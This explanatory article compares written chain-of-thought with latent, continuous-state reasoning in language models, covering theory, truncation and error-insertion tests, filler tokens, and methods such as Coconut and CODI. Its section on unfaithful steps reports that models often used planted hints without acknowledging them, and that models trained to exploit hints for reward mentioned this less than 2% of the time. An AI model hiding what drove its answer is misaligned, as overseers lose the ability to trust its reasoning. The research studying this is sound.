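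A few extra layers can therefore do far more than the same number of written tokens, because a layer updates the hidden states at every position at once, while a written token passes on a single choice from the vocabulary. Ten rounds of merging will handle a thousand swaps, and doubling the list adds only one round. Writing out the state after each swap takes a thousand steps for the original list and two thousand for the doubled one.

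Xu and Sato examined this difference in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). Their "latent thought" is latent reasoning in which the model repeatedly updates continuous states, for instance by looping its layers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) expresses the contrast in two equations:

$$\text{written: } y_{t+1} = \text{Decode}(\text{Transform}(x_t, S_t)) \qquad \text{latent: } z_{t+1} = \text{Transform}(z_t, S_t)$$

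Here $S_t$ is what the model has stored from earlier steps. Both methods apply the network repeatedly, but only a written chain of thought turns each result into a token. Xu and Sato proved that latent reasoning allows efficient parallel computation, while a chain of thought is inherently sequential. They also cite Saunshi and colleagues' result that looped transformers can reproduce any deterministic computation a chain of thought performs, in the same number of iterations.

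Written steps have an advantage when the model samples them at random. Suppose someone wants to know how many lists of six swaps return cup A to position 1. With ten possible swaps at each turn, there are a million lists. A model could write a thousand random lists, track cup A through each one and count the successes. It would find about 210, which suggests a total of about 210,000. The exact figure, 212,500, is easy to calculate, but many counting problems have no known efficient exact method, and for some of them more careful sampling can still give a good approximation. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* shows that sampled chains make this kind of approximate counting possible. The benefit comes from the random sampling and has little to do with language, so a latent system that added randomness to its states might gain it too.

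### From theorems to trained models

Training may not find parameters that solve a problem, even when a proof shows that they exist, as Bai and colleagues' work on multiplication illustrates. For the cups problem, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* reports that trained models learn shortcuts that work on lists of the lengths they trained on but fail on longer ones. Training also doesn't automatically teach a model to write useful steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that rewarding correct final answers can teach a transformer to work step by step, but only with suitable training data.

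The upper limits, by contrast, apply however the model was trained. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a transformer without its chain can do only what a single pass can compute, and that no shallow computation could produce a chain close to the original. Once the chain exists, a single pass can read off the answer, as it can from the last line of the cup table. In tests on tasks with a known ceiling, small transformers without their chains scored as the theory predicted, whether or not they had been trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can bring a model closer to the ceiling for immediate answers but cannot raise that ceiling.

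Real problems may be too short for these limits to matter. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of the longest input a model can take. A list of swaps that long would need at most 18 rounds of merging. Even if each round took two layers, a 36-layer model could in principle follow five cups through any list it could read, without writing anything down. If a model loses track after 20 swaps, which need only five rounds, it is probably because training did not teach it to merge, rather than because it ran out of layers.

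Chains of if-then rules are a better candidate for a practical limit. In the worst case, each conclusion depends on the one before, and nobody knows a general way to compress hundreds of dependent inferences into a few dozen rounds of computation. A model that answers without writing out steps could therefore have too few layers for chains as long as those people encounter.

The theorems treat a token as a symbol from a finite list, so the written steps don't have to be in words. For the cups, a model could write C B A D E or use 120 arbitrary symbols, one for each order, and the proof would be the same. Describing each move in English would only make the chain longer. The theory therefore supports the claim that written symbols extend what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute, but it gives no special role to natural language. For deterministic problems, looped layers can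 in theory replace the written symbols entirely. Whether trained latent-reasoning models can do this has to be tested experimentally.

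## Testing whether the content of the steps matters

To test whether trained models use their written steps as the theorems allow, experimenters alter the chain of thought and record what happens to the answer. The same result often has more than one possible explanation, so it helps to set these out first.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Wang's position paper, published in April 2026, compares three accounts of why a chain of thought helps:

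- On the hidden-state account, the model does the work in its hidden states and the chain reports part of it. The answer should often be detectable before the chain reaches it, and altering the right hidden states should change the answer even if the text stays the same.
- On the written-step account, the text carries the intermediate results. Altering an important step should change the answer, and equally long text without that content should not help as much.
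- On the extra-computation account, the gain comes from doing more computation, whatever its form. Other ways of spending the same amount should work about as well, such as sampling many answers and taking the most common one.

The hidden-state and written-step accounts overlap, because a written token can affect the answer only through the hidden states that the model computes when it reads the token back. If a model writes 48 and later adds it to 360, the 48 is both in the text and in the hidden states. The accounts differ on whether the model could have used the 48 without writing it.

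| What the experimenter does | If written steps do the work | If hidden states do the work | If any extra computation helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chain short | Answers are wrong until the needed steps are there | The right answer is often available early | Accuracy depends on the amount of text left, whatever it contains |
| Inserts an error | The answer follows the error | The answer usually stays the same | The answer usually stays the same |
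| Rewords the steps | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| Replaces the steps with filler | The gain disappears | Some of the gain may survive | Most of the gain survives |
| Trains a model on another problem's steps | Little or no gain | Some gain is possible | Most of the gain survives |

### Cutting the chain short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the first four of these tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains for each question, with an average length of four sentences. They then cut each chain after every sentence, as well as before the first, and had the model answer from what was left. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

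| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The last two columns are rough averages over all the points where the researchers cut the chain or inserted an error. On ARC Easy, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without its chain. On AQuA, the answer usually depended on the last two sentences. Cutting the chain on LogiQA changed about a quarter of the answers, but the full chain raised accuracy by only one point, so steps can influence an answer without improving it.

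How much a model relies on its steps also depends on what it can do without them. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models relied less on their steps as they got larger and as the problems got easier.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut the much longer chains of reasoning models. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on school word problems and AIME problems in 11 languages. An early correct answer might simply repeat a number that the chain has already stated, so they devised a score that discounts such cases:

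$$\text{latent reasoning score} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of the chain that the model may see, $a(r)$ is the share of problems it gets right with that fraction, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correctly solved problems where the visible text already contains the answer. If a model gets 60% of problems right from half a chain, and that half already contains the answer in a quarter of those cases, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

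The largest model scored 0.53 on the school problems in English and 0.06 on AIME. Part of the drop reflects the difficulty of AIME, because the score counts only problems the model gets right. But early answers of any kind were also rare on AIME. Averaged over all the cuts, accuracy was 75% on the school problems and 18% on AIME.

Liu and colleagues conclude that on school problems the chain mainly brings out an answer that the model has already computed. Their score cannot establish this, because it counts an answer as latent even when the chain already contains the numbers needed to compute it. For example, a chain for 12 × 34 that has reached 48 and 360 does not yet contain 408, but the model only has to add the two numbers. The results with no steps are better evidence. Accuracy there was around 20% in English, French and Chinese, though the model may have memorized some of those answers.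 When the researchers changed one number in English problems that the largest model could solve without steps, at least one of its ten attempts still matched the old answer for 32% of the edited problems. About a tenth of the edited problems had kept their old answer by accident, so memory accounts for somewhat less than 32%. But the researchers didn't count how often the model found the new answer, so they can't say how many of the remaining cases involved reasoning.

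Removing only the late steps of a chain can also give a misleading result. Nemotron-32B, another model in the study, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its chain and then kept checking it. In those cases, removing the rest would not change the answer, even if the model had needed the early steps to reach it.

### Inserting an error

In the next test, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence of the chain with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct chain multiplies the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the chain to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%. The error influenced this answer, as the written-step account predicts.

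An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The question still contains the correct figure, and attention can retrieve it when the model writes the next step. The model may also have computed the correct value in its hidden states before the error appeared, which would support the hidden-state account. Or it may correct the figure in writing, in which case the recovery happened in the written steps. Reinforcement learning on final answers probably encourages such corrections, since a chain that corrects an error still earns the reward.

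The test may also understate how much models rely on their steps. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the inserted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so some of the remaining sentences may have left the reasoning intact. Multiple-choice questions also hide some effects, because a model that calculates a wrong value may still pick the correct option if it is the closest to that value.

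In a stricter experiment, the model would have to answer immediately after the altered step, so it couldn't correct the change in writing first. The experiment would also include the control that Wang recommends, an equally large change to the text that doesn't alter the relevant content.

### Rewording the steps

All three accounts predict that rewording will make no difference. Rewording tests another possibility, that useful information is hidden in the model's choice of words or punctuation. Lanham and colleagues had a language model rephrase the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. They left out the end because it usually states the answer. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all tasks, so the gain probably did not come from the exact phrasing.

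This doesn't prove that the steps mean what they appear to mean. Suppose a model tracking the five cups always wrote A for cup B and B for cup A, then switched them back at the end. A reader would take the lines about those cups to be wrong, but the model could still rely on them completely. Paraphrasing the steps would not reveal the swap, because a good paraphrase keeps the letters.

### Replacing the steps with filler

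Lanham and colleagues also replaced each chain of thought with dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not improve on any task and fell slightly on some, so extra tokens alone did not give that model the benefit of written steps.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use meaningless filler tokens, such as repeated dots, for extra computation. The model had to decide whether a list contained three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a four-layer model got 66% right without filler, which is close to guessing, and 100% with it.

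The dots help because the model can check many combinations at once. At each dot, one layer can add two of the numbers and the next can check whether a third completes the sum. The final position then checks whether there was a match at any dot. Pfau and colleagues tested this by freezing most of a model trained on lists of 14 numbers and giving it fewer dots. A list of 14 numbers has 91 pairs, and the model had originally used 184 dots. With 60% of the dots, or about 110, it still reached 98% accuracy, as one would expect if each pair needs only one dot.

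The model learned to use the dots only when its training mixed examples that listed the sums of pairs with examples that had dots in their place. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on the longer lists. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach the model to use dots either. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed at its position, so it cannot carry a result back to the first layer as a written number can. Dots therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, but they do not let it work through a longer series of dependent steps.

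Larger models now benefit from filler without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, solved 45% of 907 mostly easy competition problems, and 51% when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. Repeating the problem five times or adding 300 words of dummy Latin had the same effect. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved about 91%. Filler therefore added about 6 points, compared with about 45 for written reasoning, although the comparison is loose because the written chains could be far longer.

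*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger gains from filler on some tasks in two open models not trained with reinforcement learning for chains of thought. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On sums of two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points and Kimi K2 eight. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because tokens cannot attend to text that comes after them.

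Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens to look at what the models were computing. This technique converts a hidden state from a middle layer into token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. In the addition problems, the first number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually there but the total was missing.

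The researchers tested whether the answer depended on these hidden states by copying the stored states at the filler positions from one system of equations to another. This changed the answer 35% of the time. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6% of cases, so most changes damaged the calculation without replacing it. Still, the copied states made the other problem's answer much more likely, typically raising its rank among the possible next tokens from 236th to 15th.

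The success of meaningless text supports the extra-computation account, but the answer also depended on particular hidden states, as the hidden-state account predicts. On the equations, the model still computed differently with written steps than with filler. With filler, the intermediate values were spread over many positions but formed in the same order across the layers as when the model answered immediately. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

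Wang treats filler as the most direct support for the extra-computation account, but states that account in terms of serial computation, which filler does not provide. Filler does not match a full chain, but this is weak evidence against the account because the full chain's extra gain might come from serial depth, the content of the steps, or both.

### Training on steps from another problem

All of these tests alter the steps of a trained model. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, altered the steps during training. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models trained only on mazes and solutions. Others also trained on traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, which listed each cell the algorithm considered and its estimated cost. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with another maze's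 trace.

They first trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, and later trained Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 mazes. All the training mazes were of one type, without loops. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Model and test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, same type as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
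| Small model, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Small model, open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, same type as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

The small models benefited as much from swapped traces as from correct ones, and sometimes more. None of the traces written by the swapped-trace model was valid for the maze it was given. Reinforcement learning on correct solutions then raised its success on familiar mazes to 99.5% without making any of its traces valid. When the researchers swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. This suggested to them that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

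The gain may also come from the irrelevant trace acting like filler, or from training on traces teaching the model how mazes work in general. Removing the trace at test time would help separate these effects. The maze task is unusual because its answer is a path of many cells, which the model writes one at a time. Each move can build on the last, so the answer provides some of the serial steps that the trace does not.

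*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, on a school-mathematics task, models trained on correct traces did far better on longer problems than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled ones. But even the models trained on correct traces wrote more invalid traces as problems got longer. Among their correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. Half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every format and arithmetic check.

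The Qwen3-8B results are also evidence against concluding that content is generally unimportant. Valmeekam and colleagues consider them largely consistent with the results for small models, because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original Qwen3-8B, which solved 1.3% of the familiar mazes. But training on solutions alone did slightly better than training on swapped traces. On long corridors, correct traces added 21 points to the solutions-only score, while swapped traces added nothing.

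A small model trained from scratch only on mazes has never seen the word "close" or a pair of coordinates used with any other meaning. A pretrained model has learned from billions of sentences in which later statements depend on the meaning of earlier ones, and it may keep using text that way. Results can also fail to carry over in the other direction, since Pfau and colleagues' small models needed special training to use filler and some large models do not. Even among large models, the ability to use filler is uneven. Brauer and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained a little from filler on one task and nothing on another.

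### Unfaithful steps can still be useful

A model's chain of thought is partly unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Experimenters test for this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. They then select the cases where the hint changed the answer and count how often the chain mentions the hint.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts the results of Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which gave models six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the selected cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young tested 12 open models with the same six kinds of hint and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

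The exact rates depend heavily on the method. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young reports that three automatic ways of grading the same 10,276 chains gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, something outside the written steps influenced the answer, but the steps may still have mattered. For example, the model might choose a method because of the hint and then depend on every line of the calculation. A model can also mention a hint and then write steps that have no effect on the answer. Faithfulness and usefulness therefore need separate tests. Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint and checking whether the model reports its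 influence, and usefulness by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

### How well the hidden-state account holds up

Wang ran experiments on three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to support making hidden states the default place to look for reasoning. The experiments compared three accounts of reasoning, each with its own set of methods. These included written plans and scratchpads for the written-step account, direct adjustment of hidden states for the hidden-state account, and repeated sampling or search for the extra-computation account. Wang compared the best method from each set using equal compute.

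| Task | Best set of methods | Lead over the next best, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school word problems) | Hidden states | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine documents) | Written steps | 2.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Extra computation | 3.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | None | 0.6 |

The leads are small, and Wang's task setup favoured the expected winners. On HotpotQA, the system had to follow an explicit plan for finding documents. On MATH, it could search among candidate answers using a verifier. The comparison also measures which added method helps most. This may differ from how a model reasons without those methods.

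Wang's interventions on the school problems address that question more directly. Disabling a selected part of the hidden state reduced performance by 8.6 points more than a comparable dummy intervention. Corrupting the text while keeping that hidden state intact reduced performance by 4.9 points less than the reverse. But if the model uses the same hidden state to read its own steps, disabling it would also prevent the model from using the text. The timing of the signal suggests that the steps contribute something. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a readout of the hidden state scored 0.69 at the end of the question and 0.84 just before the answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

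The hidden-state account fits easy problems best. Lanham and colleagues' model rarely needed its chain for school science, and the models in the multilingual study could solve some school mathematics before writing anything. But those models seldom had the answer early on AIME, even though no external solver forced them to rely on their text. Errors in the chain also changed the answer most often on algebra questions. The case for Wang's default is therefore weakest on the problems where written steps help most.

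On those harder problems, the evidence does not yet show whether the steps help because of their content or because they add serial computation. Separating the two requires giving a model more serial computation without words, for example by feeding its hidden states back in as input.

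## Replacing words with continuous states

When a model takes its own hidden states as input, each pass builds on the previous one and the model writes no words in between. If it reasons as well this way as it does with a chain of thought, words are not essential to its reasoning.

A fair comparison of words with continuous states needs the same starting network, the same training problems and the same number of passes before the answer. It also needs a model that had the same training but answers immediately, since the training alone may account for a good score. A poor score for continuous states would not prove that language is necessary, because removing the words also removes the step of choosing one item from a fixed list for each token. A chain of arbitrary symbols would keep that step while containing no language.

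Researchers have concentrated on two designs, which *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) calls horizontal and vertical. Horizontal methods, of which Coconut is the best known, add a series of continuous states after the question, one at a time. Vertical methods do the extra computation inside the model's layers. Recurrent depth, for example, runs the same layers several times.

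### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary language model uses its last hidden state to pick a token, and its next input is that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Coconut skips the token and uses the last hidden state itself as the next input. The hidden state and the embedding have the same length, so the network needs no new layers. Each hidden state reused this way is called a continuous thought. A marker after the question starts the thoughts, and a second marker ends them after a fixed number. The model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

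Nobody can supply examples of good continuous thoughts, so training begins with written steps and removes them gradually. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, discuss a problem about Carmen, who needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Coconut's training would treat it like this:

| Stage | What stands between the question and the answer, 70 |
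|---|---|
| Start | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | Two continuous thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | Four continuous thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | Six continuous thoughts |

Training adjusts the network only to make the remaining text more probable, and never compares a thought with the step it replaced. At stage 2, thoughts that carry 30 and 40 would make that text more probable. Training is slow because the thoughts must be computed one after another. An ordinary transformer can learn from every token of a written chain in a single pass, while an example with six thoughts takes seven passes.

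### Arithmetic and graph search

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on GSM8K-style school math problems and on ProsQA, a task they created. Each ProsQA problem lists statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and asks which category something belongs to. The answer lies at the end of a path of up to six links, and many other paths lead elsewhere. For ProsQA, they replaced each written step with one continuous thought.

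| Training and reasoning | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens | ProsQA accuracy (%) | ProsQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 16.5 | 2.2 | 76.7 | 8.2 |
| Steps gradually removed, nothing in their place | 21.6 | 2.3 | 95.5 | 8.2 |
| Steps gradually replaced by pause tokens | 24.1 | 2.2 | 96.6 | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 8.2 | 97.0 | 14.2 |
| Coconut without the gradual stages | 14.4 | 8.2 | 76.1 | 14.2 |
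| Written steps | 42.9 | 25.0 | 77.5 | 49.4 |

On arithmetic, written steps scored about 9 points higher than Coconut but used three times as many tokens. On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher with less than a third of the tokens. These token counts include continuous thoughts but not pause tokens, which are a kind of filler. The written steps in the arithmetic training set are equations, so the arithmetic result compares continuous states with symbols and provides little evidence about English.

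Hao and colleagues think Coconut does well on ProsQA because a continuous thought can represent several paths at once. To check this, they made the model switch back to words after one or two thoughts and recorded which category it was likely to name next. In one problem, four categories were possible first steps. After one thought, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which can only be reached through a different first step, so the model had not committed to "lempus" after the first thought. They compare this to breadth-first search, which examines every path one link deep before going further.

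### Rounding off errors

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, explain both halves of the result by what happens when a model picks a token. Suppose the hidden state after Carmen's first step points to 30 but is slightly off. If the model writes 30, the next pass receives exactly the input it would have received without the error. A continuous thought passes the error on. If every step adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the $d$ numbers in the state, and stretches the existing error by a factor $L$, the expected squared error after $M$ steps is

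$$\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

With $L = 1.2$, the error after six steps is 18 times that of a single step. With $L = 0.9$, it is only 3.8 times as large and would never exceed 5.3 times, no matter how long the chain. The argument is therefore strong only for networks that do not shrink errors much. Zou and colleagues also define $L$ as the most that a step can stretch an error, so their formula gives an upper limit, although they present it as an exact value.

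Picking a token also has a drawback. An error large enough to change the token becomes part of the text, and a model that has written the first link of a wrong path tends to continue along it. In one ProsQA problem, the model that wrote out its steps reached a dead end and then made up a link to get out.

Zou and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2's internal states. When the model wrote out its steps, accuracy held steady until the noise reached a threshold, then collapsed. Coconut's accuracy fell from the start, and faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA. This fits the explanation, though the researchers added the noise at different points, in Coconut's hidden states and just before the output in the model that wrote out its steps.

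A more serious problem for the account of ProsQA is that Coconut's lead comes mostly from the way it was trained, so it is little evidence that continuous thoughts keep paths open. GPT-2 reached 95.5% after the same gradual training with nothing in place of the removed steps, so continuous thoughts can account for at most 1.5 of Coconut's 97 points. Zou and colleagues reprint the results without that row or the one for pause tokens, but *BDH-CQ* (2026) mentions that these controls recover much of Coconut's result on logic tasks.

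Continuous thoughts compare more favorably with the controls on GSM8K. Gradual training alone raised accuracy by 5 points over training on answers, and pause tokens added another 2.5. Replacing the pause tokens with continuous thoughts added a further 10 points. Since pause tokens, like other filler, add no serial depth, this last gain is good evidence that serial depth helps even without words.

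### Giving continuous thoughts a fairer chance

Adding more thoughts to Coconut does not seem to close the remaining gap on GSM8K, which suggests that the gap isn't due to Coconut making fewer passes than the model that wrote out its steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested Coconut with between 6 and 21 thoughts, and accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5%. The extra passes used up most of the method's speed advantage.

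CODI, a successor to Coconut, improves on it with better training. It trains one network both as a teacher that writes out the steps and as a student that uses a fixed number of continuous thoughts instead. The student learns to answer correctly and to match the teacher's hidden state at a position just before the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared CODI and Coconut on GPT-2 and on a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

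| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Written steps | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

With GPT-2, CODI matched written steps on arithmetic, using 12 tokens instead of 31. CODI also passes its thoughts from step to step without rounding, so accumulated errors cannot fully explain Coconut's worse result. With the larger model, written steps came within 4 points of both methods on ProsQA, so the 20-point difference in GPT-2 is a poor guide to language models in general.

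These models still differed in what they had been trained on, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could each answer immediately, with written steps or with continuous thoughts. On the logic tasks, continuous thoughts did no better than immediate answers for Coconut, and the difference for CODI was within 0.4 points. On arithmetic, written steps still did better than continuous thoughts. This comparison is the closest to a fair test so far, although the number of passes still differed.

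Both methods depend on written steps during training. Without the gradual stages, Coconut did no better than a model trained only on answers. Zou and colleagues offer a proof that training without these stages must fail, but they assume that the thoughts a model develops by itself are worse than ideal ones, which is most of what they set out to prove. The results do show that these small models learned to work without written steps by practising with them first.

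### Do the thoughts carry out steps?

A model could score well without using its continuous thoughts, and this seems to happen on logic tasks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the thoughts early and made the models answer. On ProsQA, the answers were almost always the same with no thoughts as with six. Models trained to write their steps needed between 47% and 98% of them to reach their final answer.

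The model doesn't need its continuous thoughts to find the answer, even though Hao and colleagues had found that ProsQA accuracy rose with the number of thoughts. When their model used fewer thoughts, it had to write out more of the path in words and could choose a wrong step, so accuracy may have risen because there was less left to write. The model may still search for a path while it reads the question, or when it is allowed all its thoughts.

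In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models and drew a more sweeping conclusion, calling continuous thoughts placeholders. They gave each model the continuous thoughts it had produced for a different question. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 61% on the MMLU exam with or without the swap. When they swapped written chains instead, its accuracy fell from 63% to 43%. Three other models showed the same contrast.

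The choice of task weakens this conclusion. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts on a logic task, ProntoQA, but the swap was tested on MMLU, where even written reasoning steps help little outside mathematics. If the continuous thoughts contributed nothing to the answers on MMLU, swapping them would not change those answers.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on questions that came with a passage hinting at the correct answer. Its accuracy was close to 100% when the hint was right, 13% without a hint and almost zero when the hint was wrong. They attribute this reliance on hints to the continuous thoughts, because it rose sharply after the first round of training, when continuous thoughts began to replace written steps. But later rounds also gave the model more practice with the hints. Training a model on the same questions with written steps throughout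 would show which of the two was responsible.

Arithmetic gives better evidence that the thoughts contribute to the answer. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one continuous thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models. In several of the models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of GSM8K answers, compared with mostly under 10% of answers to commonsense questions. More GSM8K problems also became solvable as the number of thoughts rose to six, while commonsense scores levelled off after the first few. Written steps also help most in mathematics. However, changing a written step mainly affected the next step, while changing an early thought often skipped the middle thoughts and affected the last.

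Dilgren and Wiegreffe could read some of the thoughts by converting each one into token probabilities with the same technique as the logit lens. For Carmen's problem, the most probable numbers were 30, 40 and 70, in the same order as in the written solution. They found a complete solution of this kind in 65% to 93% of correctly solved problems, depending on the model, if they counted the numbers in the question as part of it. Solutions taken from other problems appeared in at most 8%.

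A number can be decoded from a model's continuous state without being used in the calculation, so the researchers also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded steps changed to match. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, every step passed all three such checks in 67% of correctly solved problems. The larger Llama version did much worse, so the result may not carry over to larger models. Both methods also train models on written solutions, so it is less surprising that the models' continuous thoughts resemble those solutions.

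Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, also report that continuous thoughts correspond to written steps, and they describe the thoughts as faithful encodings that steer the answer. Small edits chosen to favour the correct answer did change the model's output in up to 24% of cases. But removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers, and transplanting a full set of thoughts from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting a written chain changed 95%. A continuous thought can therefore resemble a written step, and editing it can change the answer, even when the model hardly relies on it.

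### Problems that cannot be compressed

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task with an adjustable number of dependent steps. The model receives a list of numbers and starts with the first. At each step, it multiplies its running value by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For example, if the running value is 7 and the next number is 10, it gets 71 and keeps 21.

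The researchers trained a three-layer CODI model on this task. On two-step problems, the intermediate value was readable in all six thoughts, and accuracy fell to 3.8% when they stopped the answer position from reading the thoughts and their markers. But the value had already formed at the marker before the first thought, so the thoughts seem to have stored the value more than they calculated it. On three-step problems, both intermediate values were readable. With four or more steps, only the last one or two were readable, and allowing up to 20 thoughts on the longest lists did not change this.

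The model can do this because keeping only the remainder after division by 50 erases information. Starting from 12 instead of 7 gives 121, which also leaves a remainder of 21, so after a multiplication by 10 the difference between 7 and 12 no longer affects the answer. About 59% of the possible multipliers erase some information in this way, and the answer usually depends on a rough summary of the early numbers and the exact values of the last few.

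When the researchers divided by 41, a prime number, no multiplier erased information. The starting values 7 and 12 now led to different results, 30 and 39, and every number in the list still affected the answer. On long lists, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate values disappeared from the thoughts. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task with no arithmetic, where they could directly set how many updates erased information.

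Shuffling cups is a problem of the second kind, because a swap never makes two different arrangements the same. CODI's continuous thoughts therefore broke down on the kind of problem where written steps have the clearest theoretical advantage. This result comes from a three-layer model trained with one method, so it doesn't settle what continuous thoughts can do, and looped layers can in theory track the cups. But it suggests that some successes on long problems occur because the problems need fewer steps than they appear to.

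### Exploring in hidden states and checking in words

If continuous states are good for exploring and tokens for exact work, a model might use both. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts in hidden states and then switches to an ordinary chain of thought. The first version needs no training. After the question, a fixed matrix converts each last-layer hidden state into a form that the bottom layer can accept, and the model continues without choosing tokens. At every step, the system checks which token the model would have written, and it switches to words if that token would have ended the text or if the probabilities are spread very widely over the vocabulary. The written reasoning can draw on everything stored during the hidden-state steps.

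The researchers applied this to Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. Token counts include the silent steps.

| Benchmark | Words only (%) | LaTER (%) | Tokens, words only | Tokens, LaTER |
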